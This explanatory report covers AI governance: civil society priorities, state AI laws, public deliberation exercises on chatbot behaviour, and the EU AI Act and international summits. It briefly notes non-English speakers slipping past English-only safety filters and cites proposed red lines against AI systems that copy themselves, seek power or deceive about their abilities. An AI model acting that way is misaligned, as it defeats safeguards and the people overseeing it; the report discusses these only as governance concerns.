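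Experts do not divide neatly into two camps over which AI risks worry them most. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three that concerned them most, out of 24 types of risk, for the period to 2030. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8 percent), centralisation of power (23.5 percent) and disinformation (22.1 percent). Even the top concern was chosen only about twice as often as the 12.5 percent expected if experts had picked at random.

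### What each can offer the other

According to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, safety papers almost never use participatory methods, in which the people a system affects help design or judge it. Ethics papers rarely use the safety field's techniques for tracing what happens inside a model. The two communities therefore have different skills to offer.

Suppose a hospital's transcription software invents a drug the doctor never mentioned. A nurse can notice the mistake, and a patients' organisation can collect similar cases from other hospitals and press the regulator to act. Neither the nurse nor the organisation can find out why the model invents text or whether other products share the fault. A safety researcher can, but might never hear of the problem without their reports.

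*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) recommends incident reporting of this kind. It came out of the Columbia Convening, a meeting of more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists in San Francisco in November 2024. The paper gives four reasons for involving outsiders in safety work: they know about local conditions and failures that developers miss; they can offset the conflicts of interest of companies that would profit from a release; people affected by a system have a democratic claim to a voice in it; and wider involvement stops knowledge from collecting in a few large firms.

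They also want a wider range of people to do red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the weakness. This could reveal problems that developers miss. For example, most of the safety filters based on language models worked only in English or a handful of languages, so a Swahili speaker might get past a filter that had satisfied its English-speaking developers. An early version of one Google filter was too strict, rating comments as more toxic merely because they contained words such as "Muslim" or "gay". Muslim or gay testers would probably have found this quickly. François and colleagues warn, however, that such testing could become unpaid labour for the companies.

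The *International AI Safety Report* is a more formal example of joint work. Thirty organisations listed as civil society reviewed a draft of the 2026 edition, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Mozilla Foundation, the African Centre for Technology Studies and Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that examines algorithms for bias. Most were research institutes or specialists in technology policy. None was a trade union, major environmental group or anti-poverty charity, though one was an Indian technology industry association. The writers decided how to use the reviewers' comments, and officials had already settled much of the report's purpose.

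### The survey of 44 organisations

After the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Jeanmaire, Galissaire and colleagues (2025, *10 AI Governance Priorities*) asked civil society organisations to rank ten measures, and forty-four replied. A measure earned ten points for each first place, nine for each second place, and so on, and the researchers averaged the points.

Safety researchers have made several of the same demands. In 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing proposed "red lines" against AI systems that copy themselves without permission, seek power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive people about their abilities. The 2025 statement against superintelligence calls for a broader prohibition. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked in an open letter for protection when they warn the public.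 Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British institute that studies extreme risks, wants governments to have emergency plans and legal powers to intervene in a crisis.

| Rank | Measure | Score | Do safety researchers ask for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Legally binding red lines | 7.25 | Yes, mainly for dangerous abilities and behaviour |
| 2 | Independent audits, with penalties | 6.52 | Yes, though with less emphasis on bias |
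| 3 | Plans for managing AI crises | 5.98 | Yes |
| 4 | Protection for whistleblowers | 5.27 | Yes |
| 5 | A strong role for civil society, including groups from the Global South | 4.73 | Seldom |

The overlap is real but partly due to wording. The first measure covers systems that are "high-risk or uncontrollable" and incompatible with human rights. One organisation could have had social scoring in mind and another a model that escapes its developer's control. The second measure combines checks for bias with checks on safety promises. Organisations can campaign together for such a measure without agreeing on why they want it, but they would have to settle the difference once somebody drafted the law.

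A high average also does not prove consensus, since a measure can score well even if a few organisations rank it last. The demand for a role in governance scored slightly below the average of 4.9 across the ten measures. Protection for sustainability, equity and labour came ninth with 3.57, ahead only of regular summits. A union or climate group would probably have ranked this protection higher. The researchers circulated the survey through several civil society networks and professional channels, but everyone who replied claimed expertise in AI governance. The respondents were anonymous and included think tanks and academic institutions. The result is therefore better evidence of agreement between safety researchers and AI policy specialists than between safety researchers and civil society as a whole.

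### The fight over state AI laws

American organisations focused on present harms and those focused on catastrophic risks both opposed a budget bill, passed by the House of Representatives in May 2025, that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Congress had passed very little AI regulation of its own, so the ban threatened protections against both. It could have blocked Colorado's law against discriminatory algorithms as well as the bills on catastrophic risk then before legislators in California and New York.

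More than 100 organisations signed a letter against the ban, including Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, the Alphabet Workers Union and the Economic Policy Institute, which studies low-paid work. The Future of Life Institute and Encode, which both campaign on catastrophic risk, also opposed it. Other opponents included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, child safety groups, musicians, state attorneys general from both parties and many Republican governors. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

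The alliance was easy to form because each member was defending its own laws and nobody had to decide which harm mattered most. It also does not deserve all the credit, since many Republicans dislike federal interference with the states on any subject.

California's SB 53 was a harder test, because its supporters had to agree on what a law should contain. Its sponsors included Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, whose parent organisation is best known for promoting guaranteed incomes. The law requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It also starts planning for a public computing cluster, which could give researchers outside the big companies access to powerful machines. The law thus gave safety campaigners rules on catastrophic risk, while also taking a step towards public ownership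 of computing power for people worried about concentrated wealth. New York's governor signed a similar law on frontier models in December 2025.

Opponents of state regulation tried again that autumn, this time through the annual defence bill, and failed. In an executive order signed on December 11, 2025, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened some states' broadband funding, and asked officials to draft a federal law to override state rules. The draft was to spare state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure and governments' own purchases of AI, but the order did not exempt laws on discrimination or catastrophic risk. Such concessions can divide an alliance, because a child safety group has less reason to spend money defending Colorado's AI law if the laws it supports are secure.

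### Data centres as a shared lever

In December 2025 more than 230 organisations, led by the environmental group Food & Water Watch, asked Congress for a national moratorium on new data centres. Their main concerns were electricity bills, water and the climate. People who fear superintelligence could support the same moratorium, because fewer data centres could also slow the development of frontier models.

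How much a limit would slow frontier AI depends on how fast computing power is growing. If it doubles every year and opponents keep total capacity 10 percent below what it would have been, companies reach any given level about two months later. A 20 percent cut delays them by about four months, and a 50 percent cut by a year. The real delay could be shorter, because a company short of capacity can train its best model first and make ordinary customers wait, or build in another country. Better chips and training methods also reduce the number of buildings it needs.

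A local moratorium is therefore a weak tool against catastrophic risk, though a continental one might be stronger. It is also imprecise, because a limit on megawatts applies equally to a site that trains a dangerous model and one that stores hospital scans. A safety researcher who wants to control frontier models would usually prefer a rule about large training runs. Climate organisations would gain little from such a rule, since a kilowatt-hour produces the same emissions whatever the computer is doing.

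The interests of climate groups and safety campaigners diverge further when a company offers clean power. A gigawatt data centre would meet most of the demands that environmental organisations make if it ran entirely on new wind and solar farms, took no water from the local supply and paid for its own power lines. Greenpeace might still object on other grounds, but a group concerned only with emissions would have little reason to oppose it. PauseAI's objection would remain, because clean electricity does not make a model easier to control. If climate groups dropped their opposition in return for clean power, safety campaigners would lose their most numerous allies just as construction became easier.

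### Open models

Open-weight models cause a different division. Their developers publish the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, so anyone can download, run and change it. Organisations in poorer countries value this because it makes them less dependent on foreign suppliers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics papers on open-weight models tend to focus on liability and accountability, while safety papers study them mainly as a source of misuse. Developers cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, and users can remove its safeguards.

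François and colleagues conclude that openness can improve safety by letting outsiders inspect models and build their own protections. Their group included people from Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face, companies with a commercial interest in open models. They concentrated on accidents and on misuse by people with little skill, and set aside highly capable attackers, so their conclusion is stronger for a crop-advice model or a hospital translator than for a model that could help an expert attack a power grid.

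A rule could separate these cases by restricting only open models that show dangerous abilities in tests. Most development organisations would lose little at first, since they rarely need the largest models. But small models improve, and one that can run in a clinic may eventually show the same abilities. The organisations would then have to choose between independence from foreign suppliers and protection from misuse, a choice that safety researchers' test results could inform but not settle.

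## Can members of the public judge questions of AI risk?

Deliberative democrats want ordinary citizens to help decide how much risk from AI is worth accepting. Those who would rather leave this decision to specialists doubt that citizens can make it well.

A panel of citizens would be competent if its members could learn the relevant facts, weigh competing aims, resist manipulation, and reach conclusions precise enough for an engineer or official to apply. They would not have to become specialists, just as a jury can decide who was to blame for a collapsed bridge without being able to design one. The fair comparison is with the company executives and ministers who decide now, but none of the main public participation exercises on AI has given citizens and executives the same test. AI companies have run or sponsored most of these exercises, and have mainly asked participants how chatbots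 should behave.

### Learning the facts

The largest body of evidence comes from forums that Meta has run with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, using Deliberative Polling. Participants answer a survey, read briefing material, discuss it in small groups, question experts and then answer the survey again. The organisers write the proposals and each participant rates them individually, whereas the members of a citizens' assembly write recommendations themselves.

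The October 2023 forum was about what principles should guide how AI chatbots deal with users. Over one weekend, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed 38 proposals by video, with each country meeting separately. Another 1,108 people formed control groups, which took the surveys before and after the forum but did not see the briefing material or join the discussions. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports how participants did on five factual questions. The table gives the percentage who answered each correctly before and after the forum.

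| Question | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these is a way of using chatbots? | 40 → 45 | 40 → 45 | 60 → 63 | 69 → 76 |
| What are some challenges of using them? | 23 → 26 | 31 → 43 | 33 → 47 | 51 → 63 |
| How do chatbots work? | 38 → 37 | 44 → 49 | 41 → 47 | 30 → 37 |
| What does it mean when a chatbot "hallucinates"? | 25 → 33 | 40 → 60 | 29 → 46 | 34 → 50 |
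| What data do language models learn from? | 23 → 27 | 28 → 41 | 13 → 21 | 20 → 24 |

Scores rose in 19 of the 20 comparisons, so people did learn, but not very much. The briefing material contained all the answers, yet after the forum only about a quarter of the Americans knew what data language models learn from. The results cover only participants, so part of the gain may come from seeing the same questions twice. Chang and colleagues found that on questions with a single right answer, scores rose mostly where fewer people answered "don't know" than before. This suggests that the forum filled knowledge gaps more than it corrected false beliefs, which may be harder.

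How much people need to know depends on the question. They can decide whether a chatbot should disclose that it is a chatbot without understanding training data. But a panel would need to understand training data to judge a company's claim that its model cannot help with biological weapons because the company removed the dangerous material before training. A weekend may be too short for that. The Snohomish County assembly spent three weekends on a question about the county's own services.

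### Weighing trade-offs

Participants rated each proposal from 0 to 10. To estimate the 2023 forum's effect, the researchers subtracted the change in the control group's ratings from the change in the participants' ratings. They did this for 36 proposals in each of four countries, and 30 of the 144 differences were statistically significant, compared with about seven expected by chance.

The clearest pattern concerned chatbots' memory. Compared with the control groups, participants' support for letting a chatbot use past conversations without telling the user fell by 1.1 points in Brazil, 0.6 in the United States and 0.5 in Spain, with a similar but statistically uncertain fall in Germany. But support for this use rose by between 0.5 and 1 point in Brazil, Spain and the United States if users knew about the memory and could delete their history. Participants distinguished more sharply between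 acceptable and unacceptable uses of the technology, rather than simply becoming more or less favourable to it.

This was a fairly easy trade-off, because users give up nothing by having a delete button. A harder question would have been how much worse or more expensive a chatbot they would accept in return for privacy.

Meta's next forum on AI, in October 2024, brought together 887 people from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, with another 1,033 in control groups, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025). Participants discussed how far AI agents should personalise what they do, and how agents and users should interact. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports that participants again accepted AI agents having memory if users were informed and had control.

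In November 2025 the forum became a joint project of Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and the AI developer Cohere. The 503 participants, from India and the United States, discussed how people should use AI agents and where agents are most valuable. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that they favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones, but became more open to these if, for instance, the agent had to ask for approval before finalising an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports similar findings. Neither summary mentions a control group. The approval rule is closer to a real trade-off, since an agent that keeps stopping to ask is less useful. Even so, participants were mostly weighing convenience against danger to themselves, whereas much of the argument about frontier AI is about danger to other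 people.

One of the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's polls did ask about a law. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll on Colorado's AI act, which covers automated decisions about matters such as jobs, healthcare and housing. The poll had 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, plus control groups of 273 and 67. The margin of error for the Colorado group is about 14 percentage points, so the poll could detect only large majorities there.

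### From public votes to a trained model

Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 experiment by Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, used public opinion to train a model. Anthropic trained its Claude models with a "constitution", a written list of principles. During training, an AI model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, and these choices shape how the finished model behaves. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team built an alternative list from the public's views.

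1. Recruitment. A survey company found 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region. The organisers screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends. A pilot without this filter had produced poor data, even though the organisers had tried to explain the subject.
2. Voting. On the online platform Polis, participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements about how an AI should behave, and could add their own after 30 votes. The organisers supplied 21 statements to start with, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing principles. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
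3. Moderation. The organisers removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything irrelevant, which left 275 statements. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because a training principle cannot give a model the means to do so.
4. Selection. Software divided participants into two groups according to how they had voted. The organisers then chose the statements that both groups supported.
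5. Rewriting. The organisers merged similar statements and turned them into instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".
6. Training. Anthropic trained one model on the public's constitution and another on its own, and kept everything else the same.

To select statements, the organisers estimated the share of each of the two groups that agreed with each statement, then multiplied the two shares. If 90 percent of one group and 80 percent of the other agree, a statement scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The organisers worked down from the highest score until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. The resulting cut-off was 0.723, slightly above the score in this example.

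Multiplying the groups' rates of agreement protects the smaller group. Suppose one group is twice as large as the other, and 95 percent of the larger group but only 40 percent of the smaller one agree with a statement. About 77 percent of all participants support it, but it scores 0.38 and fails. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) still warns that the process involves a kind of majority rule. The score protects only people whom the software recognises as a group, and the software found just two groups. A religious minority of 3 percent, spread across both, would have had no protection.

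About half of the ideas in the public's constitution were also in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. Models trained on the two constitutions did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and raters found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine categories tested. When someone asked whether the moon landing was fake, this model explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the other declined to answer.

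This is good evidence that lay people's views can be precise enough to use, at least after some editing. Following the public's principles did not make the model noticeably worse. But Huang and colleagues did not directly measure whether either model obeyed its constitution. Participants also judged each statement separately, without expert witnesses or group discussion. The organisers' opening statements included one that AI should put the needs of marginalised communities first and another that it should protect free speech even when the content might be harmful. A participant could agree with both, and the experiment left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

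*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic later used one clause of the public's constitution to train a released model. In January 2026 the company published a new constitution, a long explanatory document that its own staff wrote after consulting outside experts. In *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, the Collective Intelligence Project announced that it had joined the cross-industry forum and that the latest round of Global Dialogues, its own public consultation, would cover AI agents.

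### OpenAI's survey

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares public preferences with the company's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between five and 20 requests and ranked four possible answers to each request. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80 percent of the time. OpenAI cautions that the ranking model had already been trained on data about human preferences. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the Model Spec.

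OpenAI adopted some changes where participants disagreed with its Model Spec, and rejected or postponed others. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI did not adopt participants' preferences for allowing tailored political content and erotica for adults.

The political case shows what people can miss when they judge answers one at a time. A leaflet written for elderly voters in one town looks harmless, but ten million leaflets, each aimed at a different reader's fears, might not be. OpenAI's reviewers considered whether looser rules could allow mass manipulation, which participants had no particular reason to think about. OpenAI may well have been right to overrule the participants. It could also have explained the danger and asked them again, but it did not take its final proposals back to them.

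A later project, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), dealt with people's reasons as well as their preferences. It paired disputed requests with explicit criteria for a good answer, and found that scores based on these criteria could predict rankings that had not been used to build them. This makes lay judgement more precise, because engineers can apply a written criterion to answers that no participant has seen. OpenAI still has the final say. According to its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change to the Spec and staff from several departments approve the final version, with public feedback as one of several inputs.

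### How much power the public had

Ovadya and colleagues, who include two researchers at Meta, propose a scale called the Democracy Levels. It resembles Arnstein's ladder of participation, but it ranks arrangements by which parts of a decision a company or government has handed over.

- L0: The company or government decides alone.
- L1: The public informs the decision. The company chooses when to ask, sets the question and interprets the answer.
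- L2: The public produces a complete decision, which takes effect unless the company changes or vetoes it under rules fixed in advance.
- L3: The public's decision is binding, as long as it is feasible and within the agreed subject.
- L4: The company commits itself in advance to start a binding process whenever a certain condition occurs, such as the launch of a new model.
- L5: Democratic bodies also decide when and how such processes take place, with checks on one another.

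Ovadya and colleagues put Meta's forums at L1 and say that Collective Constitutional AI was arguably a move from L0 to L1. By the same definitions, the other exercises were also at L1.

| Exercise | Who set the question | Who could ignore the answer | What the company changed | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta forum, 2023 | Meta | Meta | Chatbot memory, notices to users and a more neutral default, by its own account | L1 |
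| Meta forum, 2024 | Meta | Meta | Nothing that Meta has named | L1 |
| Cross-industry forum, 2025 | The companies, with Stanford | Each company | Nothing that Meta has named | L1 |
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | Anthropic | One clause used to train a released model | L0 to L1 |
| OpenAI survey, 2025 | OpenAI | OpenAI | Parts of the Model Spec | L1 |

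None of these exercises reached L2, where the public has to produce a rule precise enough for someone to apply as written. A vague answer is enough at L1 because the company interprets it anyway. Ovadya and colleagues say that Collective Constitutional AI could have been an L2 process if Anthropic had fixed in advance how it would edit the public's principles and decide which to accept.

The changes at Meta are also hard to credit to the public. Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* says the results shaped some of the company's most basic design choices. But Meta might have built a chatbot that remembers its users anyway, because it is good for business. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, surveyed 130 people who work on AI and found that companies consult users and other outsiders mainly for commercial reasons, such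 as pleasing customers and complying with the law. The sample was not random, but the finding fits the companies' choice to ask what users want from a product and not whether to release it.

Ovadya and colleagues warn that a binding process could commit a company to a bad decision if its participants are uninformed or unrepresentative, so they assess a process's quality separately from its level of power. Meta's Oversight Board, which makes binding rulings on individual posts, is at L4, but Meta did not design it to represent the public.

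### Briefing material, volunteers and persuasive AI

Whoever writes the briefing material can steer a panel. After the 2023 forum, the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose in all four countries, by 4 to 9 percentage points. The share who had used a chatbot rose by 7 to 12 points. Participants also became more likely to agree that chatbots repeat the biases in their training data, by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States. Meta paid for the event and sells advertising alongside its own AI products, so a sceptic could call the event marketing, though a purely promotional event would probably not have produced the shift in views on bias.

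The briefing material did not move opinions in the same direction everywhere either. One proposal would have let people use a chatbot to help with their relationships without telling the other person. Compared with the control groups, support fell by 0.7 points in Brazil but rose by 0.5 in Germany. The German result is less reliable, because the two German groups already disagreed on 13 of the 36 proposals before the forum began.

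An outside advisory committee checked the 2023 material, and experts with opposing views answered participants' questions. In 2025 the reviewers included the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, and academics from two Indian universities. These safeguards are sensible, but a comparison with a control group that reads nothing cannot show whether they work. None of these forums ran a proper test, which would give some panels balanced material and others slanted material, and then check whether opposing experts could undo the resulting difference.

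A separate problem is that the participants were volunteers. In 2023 the polling company YouGov interviewed about 16,300 people from its panels, which anyone can join. Of these, a third were interested in the forum and fewer than one in ten took part. Chang and colleagues called the participants highly representative and weighted the results by age, gender and education. But nearly 60 percent of the American participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot. Four months later, the Pew Research Center found that only 23 percent of American adults had ever used ChatGPT. The control groups cannot correct for this, because their members had also volunteered.

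Self-selection matters more for whether the results represent the public than for whether lay people are competent. Only willing people would serve on a panel, so it is useful to know what they can do. But organisers should not assume that people who decline would reach the same conclusions. They could test this by offering a much larger payment to a random half of the people they invite, then comparing the opinions of those who turn up from each half.

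AI makes manipulation more of a worry. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A panel member who asks a chatbot about the day's evidence could come back the next day with different views, and the other members would not know why. A company could also use AI to write its testimony. Ministers and executives can ask chatbots for advice too, so this risk is not a reason to leave decisions to them. A panel may be safer because its members hear from people who disagree, but nobody knows whether that is enough protection.

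The forums also rely on software to run their discussions. Stanford's platform manages the queue of speakers, prompts quiet members to speak, steps in when someone is rude and helps each group write its questions for the experts. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* says Meta's AI experts are working with the lab on using AI to pick out themes as people talk. If such a system left out a minority's objection, the experts might never hear it. Organisers could publish the transcripts, have people check a sample of the summaries, and refuse to use a model made by a company with an interest in the result.

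Some proposals would replace public participants entirely with AI simulations of them. *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* (Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues, 2025) includes a critique of this approach. A simulation's output is only a guess at what people would think after hearing the evidence, and the company that builds the simulation controls its output.

### Catastrophic risk and secret evidence

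These exercises dealt with how chatbots behave towards users, what they remember and what they are allowed to do, which people can picture from their own lives. None asked participants to judge a small chance of a catastrophe, and hardly anyone can picture the difference between a one in 1,000 chance of disaster and a one in 100,000 chance. In surveys about safety, people are often willing to pay only a little more to remove a risk ten times as large. It is unclear whether discussion and expert help would correct this.

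Researchers could test fairly cheaply whether members of the public can judge questions of AI risk. They could tell ten panels that releasing a certain model carries a one in 1,000 yearly chance of a catastrophe, and tell another ten that the chance is one in 100,000. If both sets of panels approved the release equally often, the number would have had no effect on their decisions. Researchers could also describe the same risk as one in 1,000 a year to some panels and as about 1 percent over ten years to others, to see whether the wording changed their decisions. Ministers, executives and safety researchers should take the same tests, since they may do no better.

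For frontier AI, experts disagree about the probability itself. Suppose three experts put the chance of a disaster at one in ten, one in 1,000 and one in a million. The average is about 3.4 percent, almost entirely because of the first expert, while the middle estimate is 0.1 percent. A panel using the average would therefore think the risk about 34 times as great as it would using the middle estimate. The choice between them depends partly on how cautious people want to be, and the forums offer no evidence on how citizens would choose.

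Participants in these exercises were also given no classified evidence. Criminal juries offer a partial precedent for sharing it. In London in 2014 and 2015, two juries in the terrorism case against Erol Incedal heard much of the evidence in secret and faced prosecution if they revealed it. The second jury acquitted him of the main charge. Ordinary people drawn by lottery can therefore be trusted with secrets in at least some cases. But those jurors had to decide whether one man was guilty, not how much risk a country should accept, and a judge and lawyers for both sides also dealt with the secret evidence. A panel on AI would likewise need someone independent to see all the evidence and check its briefing for bias.

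## Does taking part change what governments and international bodies decide?

Members of the public may judge some questions of AI risk well, but their judgement has no effect if governments ignore it. One way to test whether taking part changed a law, treaty or agreement is to compare versions from before and after outsiders were involved, then ask whether the changes would have happened anyway.

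Outsiders have access when they can attend a meeting, speak or send in comments. They are heard when decision-makers consider their comments, which a written reply can show. They have influence when they change the decision. Organisers tend to report access, because attendance is easy to count. But an organisation can have access for years without changing any decision. Sometimes an organisation without access can still have influence, for example when a government drops a plan to avoid a protest.

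It is hard to tell from a law's drafts whether charities changed it. If a draft gives companies 15 days to report a serious AI accident, charities ask for three, and the final law says seven, the charities may have shortened the deadline by eight days. But they may have changed nothing if insurers and the police also wanted a shorter deadline, or if the ministry started at 15 days expecting to settle for seven. The charities have a stronger claim to have influenced the law if few others asked for the same change, if ministers had publicly opposed it, or if the government gave something up by agreeing to it. Comparing drafts also misses campaigns that stop lawmakers from weakening a rule, because the text stays the same.

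### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act suits this test because each institution published its own version. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021. That November, 119 organisations published their demands, with AlgorithmWatch among the leaders. The European Parliament adopted its position in June 2023 and agreed on a final text with the national governments that December.

| Subject | Commission's draft, 2021 | The organisations' demand | Final law, 2024 |
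|---|---|---|---|
| Live face recognition by police in public places | Ban with exceptions | Ban without exceptions | Ban with exceptions |
| Social scoring | Ban for public authorities | Full ban | Ban that also covers companies |
| Emotion recognition | Mainly a duty to tell people | Ban | Ban at work and in education, with medical and safety exceptions |
| Predicting who will commit a crime | Rules for high-risk systems | Ban | Ban on predictions based solely on profiling or personality |
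| Assessing effects on fundamental rights before use | No duty | Duty for every high-risk use | Duty for public bodies and some companies |
| Complaints | No right for affected people | Right to complain and obtain redress | Right to complain to a regulator, and to an explanation of some decisions |
| Environment | Voluntary codes | Public figures on resource use and emissions | Duty on developers of general-purpose models to record energy use for regulators |

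On most of these subjects, the law changed in the direction the organisations wanted, but not as far as they wanted. It is harder to say who caused the changes. The EU's data protection authorities had asked for several of the same bans in June 2021, five months before the joint statement, but digital rights groups had been campaigning against face recognition since 2020, so the dates do not show who persuaded whom. There is a stronger case that the organisations brought about the rights assessments and the complaints procedure, which the first draft lacked and which companies had little reason to want.

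Outside groups suffered their largest loss in the closed negotiations over the final text of the AI Act. The Parliament had voted for a complete ban on live face recognition in public places, but national governments insisted on exceptions for the police. Governments also secured an exemption for systems used only for national security. Police and migration authorities must register their high-risk systems, but in a part of the EU database that the public cannot see. Outside groups generally have the least room to take part when officials approve a decision, and the AI Act fits that pattern.

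Lawmakers also kept an exemption that more than 100 organisations had asked them to remove. It lets a developer whose product falls into a high-risk category decide for itself that the product poses no significant risk. Lawmakers did add some limits. The developer must register its decision and cannot use the exemption for a system that profiles people, such as a benefits agency's fraud detector.

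One possible success does not appear in the table. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for the models behind products like ChatGPT with company codes of conduct. The final law has binding rules for these models. Civil society organisations had campaigned against the proposal, but many AI researchers and most of the Parliament's negotiators opposed it too.

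Later amendments delayed some of the protections the organisations had won. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the EU finalised the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes that deferred the duties for high-risk systems by 16 months. These duties, which include fundamental rights assessments, were due to start in August 2026. More than 120 civil society organisations and unions had protested against the Commission's plans in November 2025. The bans, in force since February 2025, still apply, but a claimant flagged by a fraud detector in summer 2027 will not yet have the protection that campaigners celebrated in 2024. Studies of influence therefore need to track what happens to a law after it passes.

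### The code of practice for general-purpose AI

The AI Act leaves much of the detail on general-purpose models to a code of practice, which companies can sign to show they comply with the law. Independent experts led the drafting for the European AI Office, and nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities and civil society organisations took part. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) credits almost 430 submissions with shaping the code and the plan for monitoring it. But the AI Office collected those submissions before the first draft appeared, so readers can't compare it with an earlier text to see what the submissions changed.

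Early drafts of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice listed large-scale discrimination among the risks that developers of the most powerful models would have to assess. The third draft, in March 2025, made assessing it optional, and Reporters Without Borders left the process in protest at the weak protection for reliable information. The final code, published that July, names four risks that signatories must always assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories must also consider risks to fundamental rights, but have more freedom to decide that these need no further action.

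Technical safety researchers therefore got more of what they wanted than rights organisations did. The researchers may have persuaded the drafters, but the four risks were also the easiest for companies to accept, because the largest developers already tested for most of them. Companies also had better access to the drafters. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, which tracks lobbying in Brussels, model developers had their own workshops with the drafters, while most other participants sent written comments and voted online for one another's questions. Even so, Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

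### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights body with 46 member countries, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI in May 2024. Civil society observers could attend the negotiating committee's full meetings, but in January 2023 the committee moved the drafting to a group limited to governments that might join the treaty. The United States reportedly asked for this because it did not want its negotiating positions to become public.

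An early draft covered both public and private bodies. Under the final text, governments must apply the treaty to public authorities and to companies acting for them, but can choose to deal with other companies through "other appropriate measures". They do not have to apply it to national security. Civil society organisations had opposed both limits.

The observers' absence may not have caused the weaker text, because some of the governments that wanted a closed drafting group also wanted a narrower treaty and could have insisted on one with observers in the room. The organisations mainly lost information about which government had proposed which change, and without it they could not easily put pressure on those governments at home.

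### From Bletchley to Geneva

The first international AI summit was held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. The Trades Union Congress, Amnesty International and many smaller groups protested that it had sidelined the workers and communities AI affects most. The hosts had, however, invited a few dozen universities, research institutes and civil society organisations, many of them specialists in AI.

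| Summit | Who took part | Main subjects | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, the EU, companies and a few dozen other organisations | Risks from frontier AI | A declaration on those risks |
| Seoul, May 2024 | A smaller group, partly online | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Safety promises from 16 companies |
| Paris, February 2025 | More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries | Work, culture, AI in the public interest, trust and the environment | A declaration that the United States and Britain did not sign |
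| New Delhi, February 2026 | Governments, companies, civil society and visitors to a large exhibition | Development and wider access to AI | A voluntary declaration |

Before the Paris summit, the French organisers ran an online consultation that drew more than 10,000 people. Jobs and the environment, which had hardly featured at Bletchley Park, were official subjects in Paris. This is close to what the protesters had wanted in 2023, but other explanations for the change fit equally well. Seoul's hosts had already broadened the agenda. France also wanted to attract investors, and a programme about AI's uses as well as its dangers suited that aim. President Emmanuel Macron announced about €109 billion of investment in French AI around the time of the summit.

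The summits' wider agenda did not lead to stronger promises. When 44 organisations ranked their priorities after the Paris summit, binding red lines came first, but none of the four summits adopted any. Organisations worried about catastrophic risk have been set back since 2023, because the later summits spent a smaller share of their time on that risk.

Companies have meanwhile gained more direct access to political leaders. According to Tanner and colleagues, France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies to a working lunch with national leaders at the G7 summit in June 2026. The following month, a new AI for Good Global Commission of about 44 members brought heads of state together with chief executives and the heads of UN agencies.

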